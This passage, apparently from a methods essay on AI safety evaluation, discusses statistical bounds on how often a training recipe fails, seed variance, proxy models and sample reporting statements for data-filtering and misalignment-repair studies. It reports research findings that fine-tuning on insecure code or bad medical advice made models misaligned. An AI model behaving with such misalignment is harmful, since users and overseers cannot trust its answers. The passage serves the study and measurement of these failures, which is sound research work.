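Suppose the behaviour appears in a share p of all the models a recipe could produce. The chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound when no run shows the behaviour:

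p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none showing the behaviour | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the share of runs that would show it (%) | 95 | 63 | 39 | 26 | 14 | 5 |

A recipe that fails more than a third of the time could therefore still produce six clean runs. Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and Choi and colleagues ran each of their recipes 59 times. If one of the six runs fails, as C does in the invented example, the upper bound is 58%.

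Testing each model on more prompts doesn't lower these bounds. If six models each gave 1,000 responses without a false claim, the developer could be confident that the models' average rate of false claims on such prompts was below about 0.05%. But the bound on the share of runs would still be 39%, because the extra responses contain no information about a seventh model.

The same applies to averages. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) distinguishes the noise in sampling a model's answers from the noise between training runs. Only the sampling noise shrinks as the number of answers grows. Sampling noise was larger in that study, but in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training runs contributed roughly twice as much variance as sampling. That paper treats reruns with new seeds as a control condition, since they show "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". Adding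 prompts is worthwhile while sampling noise is larger, but after that the developer needs more training runs. Lanyon and colleagues' budget rule makes a similar trade-off between training runs and repeated treatments.

Measuring small effects takes more runs than most studies have. Epifano's interval for deleting a quarter of the bad advice, from −5.4 to +2.0 points, implies that the three paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If further seeds varied as much, it would take about 12 seeds to estimate the effect to within a point. Epifano rightly calls the result unresolved and doesn't conclude that deletion has no effect.

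### When retraining costs too much

One objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model this often. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten training runs of seven-billion-parameter models, and Chang and colleagues estimate that each run took about 15,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. At that rate, six runs with a filter and six without would take 180,000 chip-hours, and 59 runs would take 885,000. Each model trained on only 210 billion tokens, and leading systems are far larger.

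Nobody should expect such evidence for a frontier pretraining recipe, so the objection is correct on that point. But a claim made without the evidence isn't better supported just because the evidence is expensive. A developer who can't afford it can make a narrower claim or use a cheaper substitute.

For a late intervention, the best substitute for repeating the whole training recipe is to repeat only post-training from a shared base model. This tests the steps that produced the released model, and a sham intervention can go through the same steps, but it leaves out differences between pretraining runs. By Chang and colleagues' variance estimates, a developer who varied only the post-training seed would see a typical spread of about 2.1 points, compared with about 3.4 across full runs of the recipe. The resulting error bars would be fair for other models built on the same base but too narrow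 for a newly pretrained one.

A developer can also branch late in pretraining, as Lu and colleagues did. They used a branch trained on ordinary web text as the sham. But safety text protected refusal better when it came last, so a late branch may overstate the effect of spreading the same text through pretraining. Lu and colleagues had too little safety text to fill the branch, so training made 2.3 passes over it, while the web text didn't need repeating.

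Late branching can't test the most important effect of a filter, which comes from never training the model on the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered model's checkpoint from after 500 billion tokens, so other researchers could repeat the last 50 billion with and without filtering. But both versions would start from a model already trained on that text.

Full reruns are practical with small models, and some evidence suggests that the results carry over to stronger ones. Chen and colleagues built a forecasting system from fine-tuning results on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger models with new datasets. It predicted which failures would emerge, with an AUC of 0.80, where guessing would score 0.50. But these forecasts were about harm caused by fine-tuning, not whether a treatment removes it.

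The size of an effect can also change with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filters that removed medical text became more effective as pretraining compute grew, so a small proxy model would have understated their effect on larger models. For the largest models, removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting the compute spent on learning the subject more than 7,000-fold, while removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it about 30-fold.

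A proxy may also lack the problem. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code caused misalignment on both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who tested a remedy for this misalignment on small models might have found no misalignment to remove. The threshold must depend on the data, since bad medical advice misaligned Epifano's 14-billion-parameter model.

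Another proposal is to get more information from the runs one already has. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained image classifiers 50 times in each of nine set-ups. If runs with a high validation loss a third of the way through training tend to finish with low accuracy, part of the variation in final accuracy is predictable. Huang subtracts the predictable part from each run's result:

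adjusted result = Y − θ(X − mean of X),

where Y is the final accuracy, X the early loss and θ the slope relating them. This leaves the estimated difference between two models unchanged but can narrow its interval. Huang estimates θ separately for each model, because a shared adjustment could remove part of the difference being measured.

With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction was equivalent to adding about ten runs. With ten runs per model, all nine intervals became wider because estimating the slope added more noise than the adjustment removed. Searching the logs for the statistic that best predicted accuracy usually made the results worse too. Training logs therefore help least when runs are scarce, as they are for anyone training a large model. Nobody has shown that training logs predict a safety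 behaviour, and in Chang and colleagues' reruns the held-out loss stayed close to the original's while the models diverged.

Repeating post-training is the most convincing of these substitutes, provided the intervention happens after pretraining and the claim covers only one base model. For a pretraining filter, a developer could train many small models to estimate how often the filter fails at that size, and train one large model with the filter and one without to check whether a big effect survives at scale. The developer still wouldn't know how often the filter fails at full size.

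### Two reporting statements

O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study could support this statement:

Two 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on data filtered in a different way, scored no better than guessing on a strict test of hazardous biology knowledge. The baseline is one model of the same design, pretrained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered data. The difference in scores is probably too large to be chance, so filtering is the likely cause. But one pretraining run per condition is too few to tell how often either filter would fail, or whether filtering lowers general ability by a point or two.

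This is a causal claim. The data claim needs no separate test, because a model pretrained without certain documents can't have learned from them. It may still have learned the same things from documents the filter missed. The study can't support a recipe claim, because the upper bound after one clean run of each filter is 95%.

For Epifano's attempt to repair misaligned models, the statement could be:

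Another 107 training steps on correct medical answers reduced the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, averaged over three fine-tuned copies of one 14-billion-parameter model. When the same three copies were instead trained for 107 steps on ordinary chat, the rate fell to 14.9%. Against that baseline, the medical answers reduced misalignment by a further 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 19.2. Nobody has tested whether the misalignment returns after further training, or when prompts resemble the original bad advice.

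The statement says "reduced" because Epifano leaves open whether the training removed the tendency or only suppressed it. If the developer had set a threshold of 10% in advance, all three models would have passed, since three rates that average 2.4% can't include one above 7.2%. With only three passes, however, the upper bound on the share of retrained models that would fail is 63%, so the developer could report that the repair worked on these three models, but not that it works reliably.
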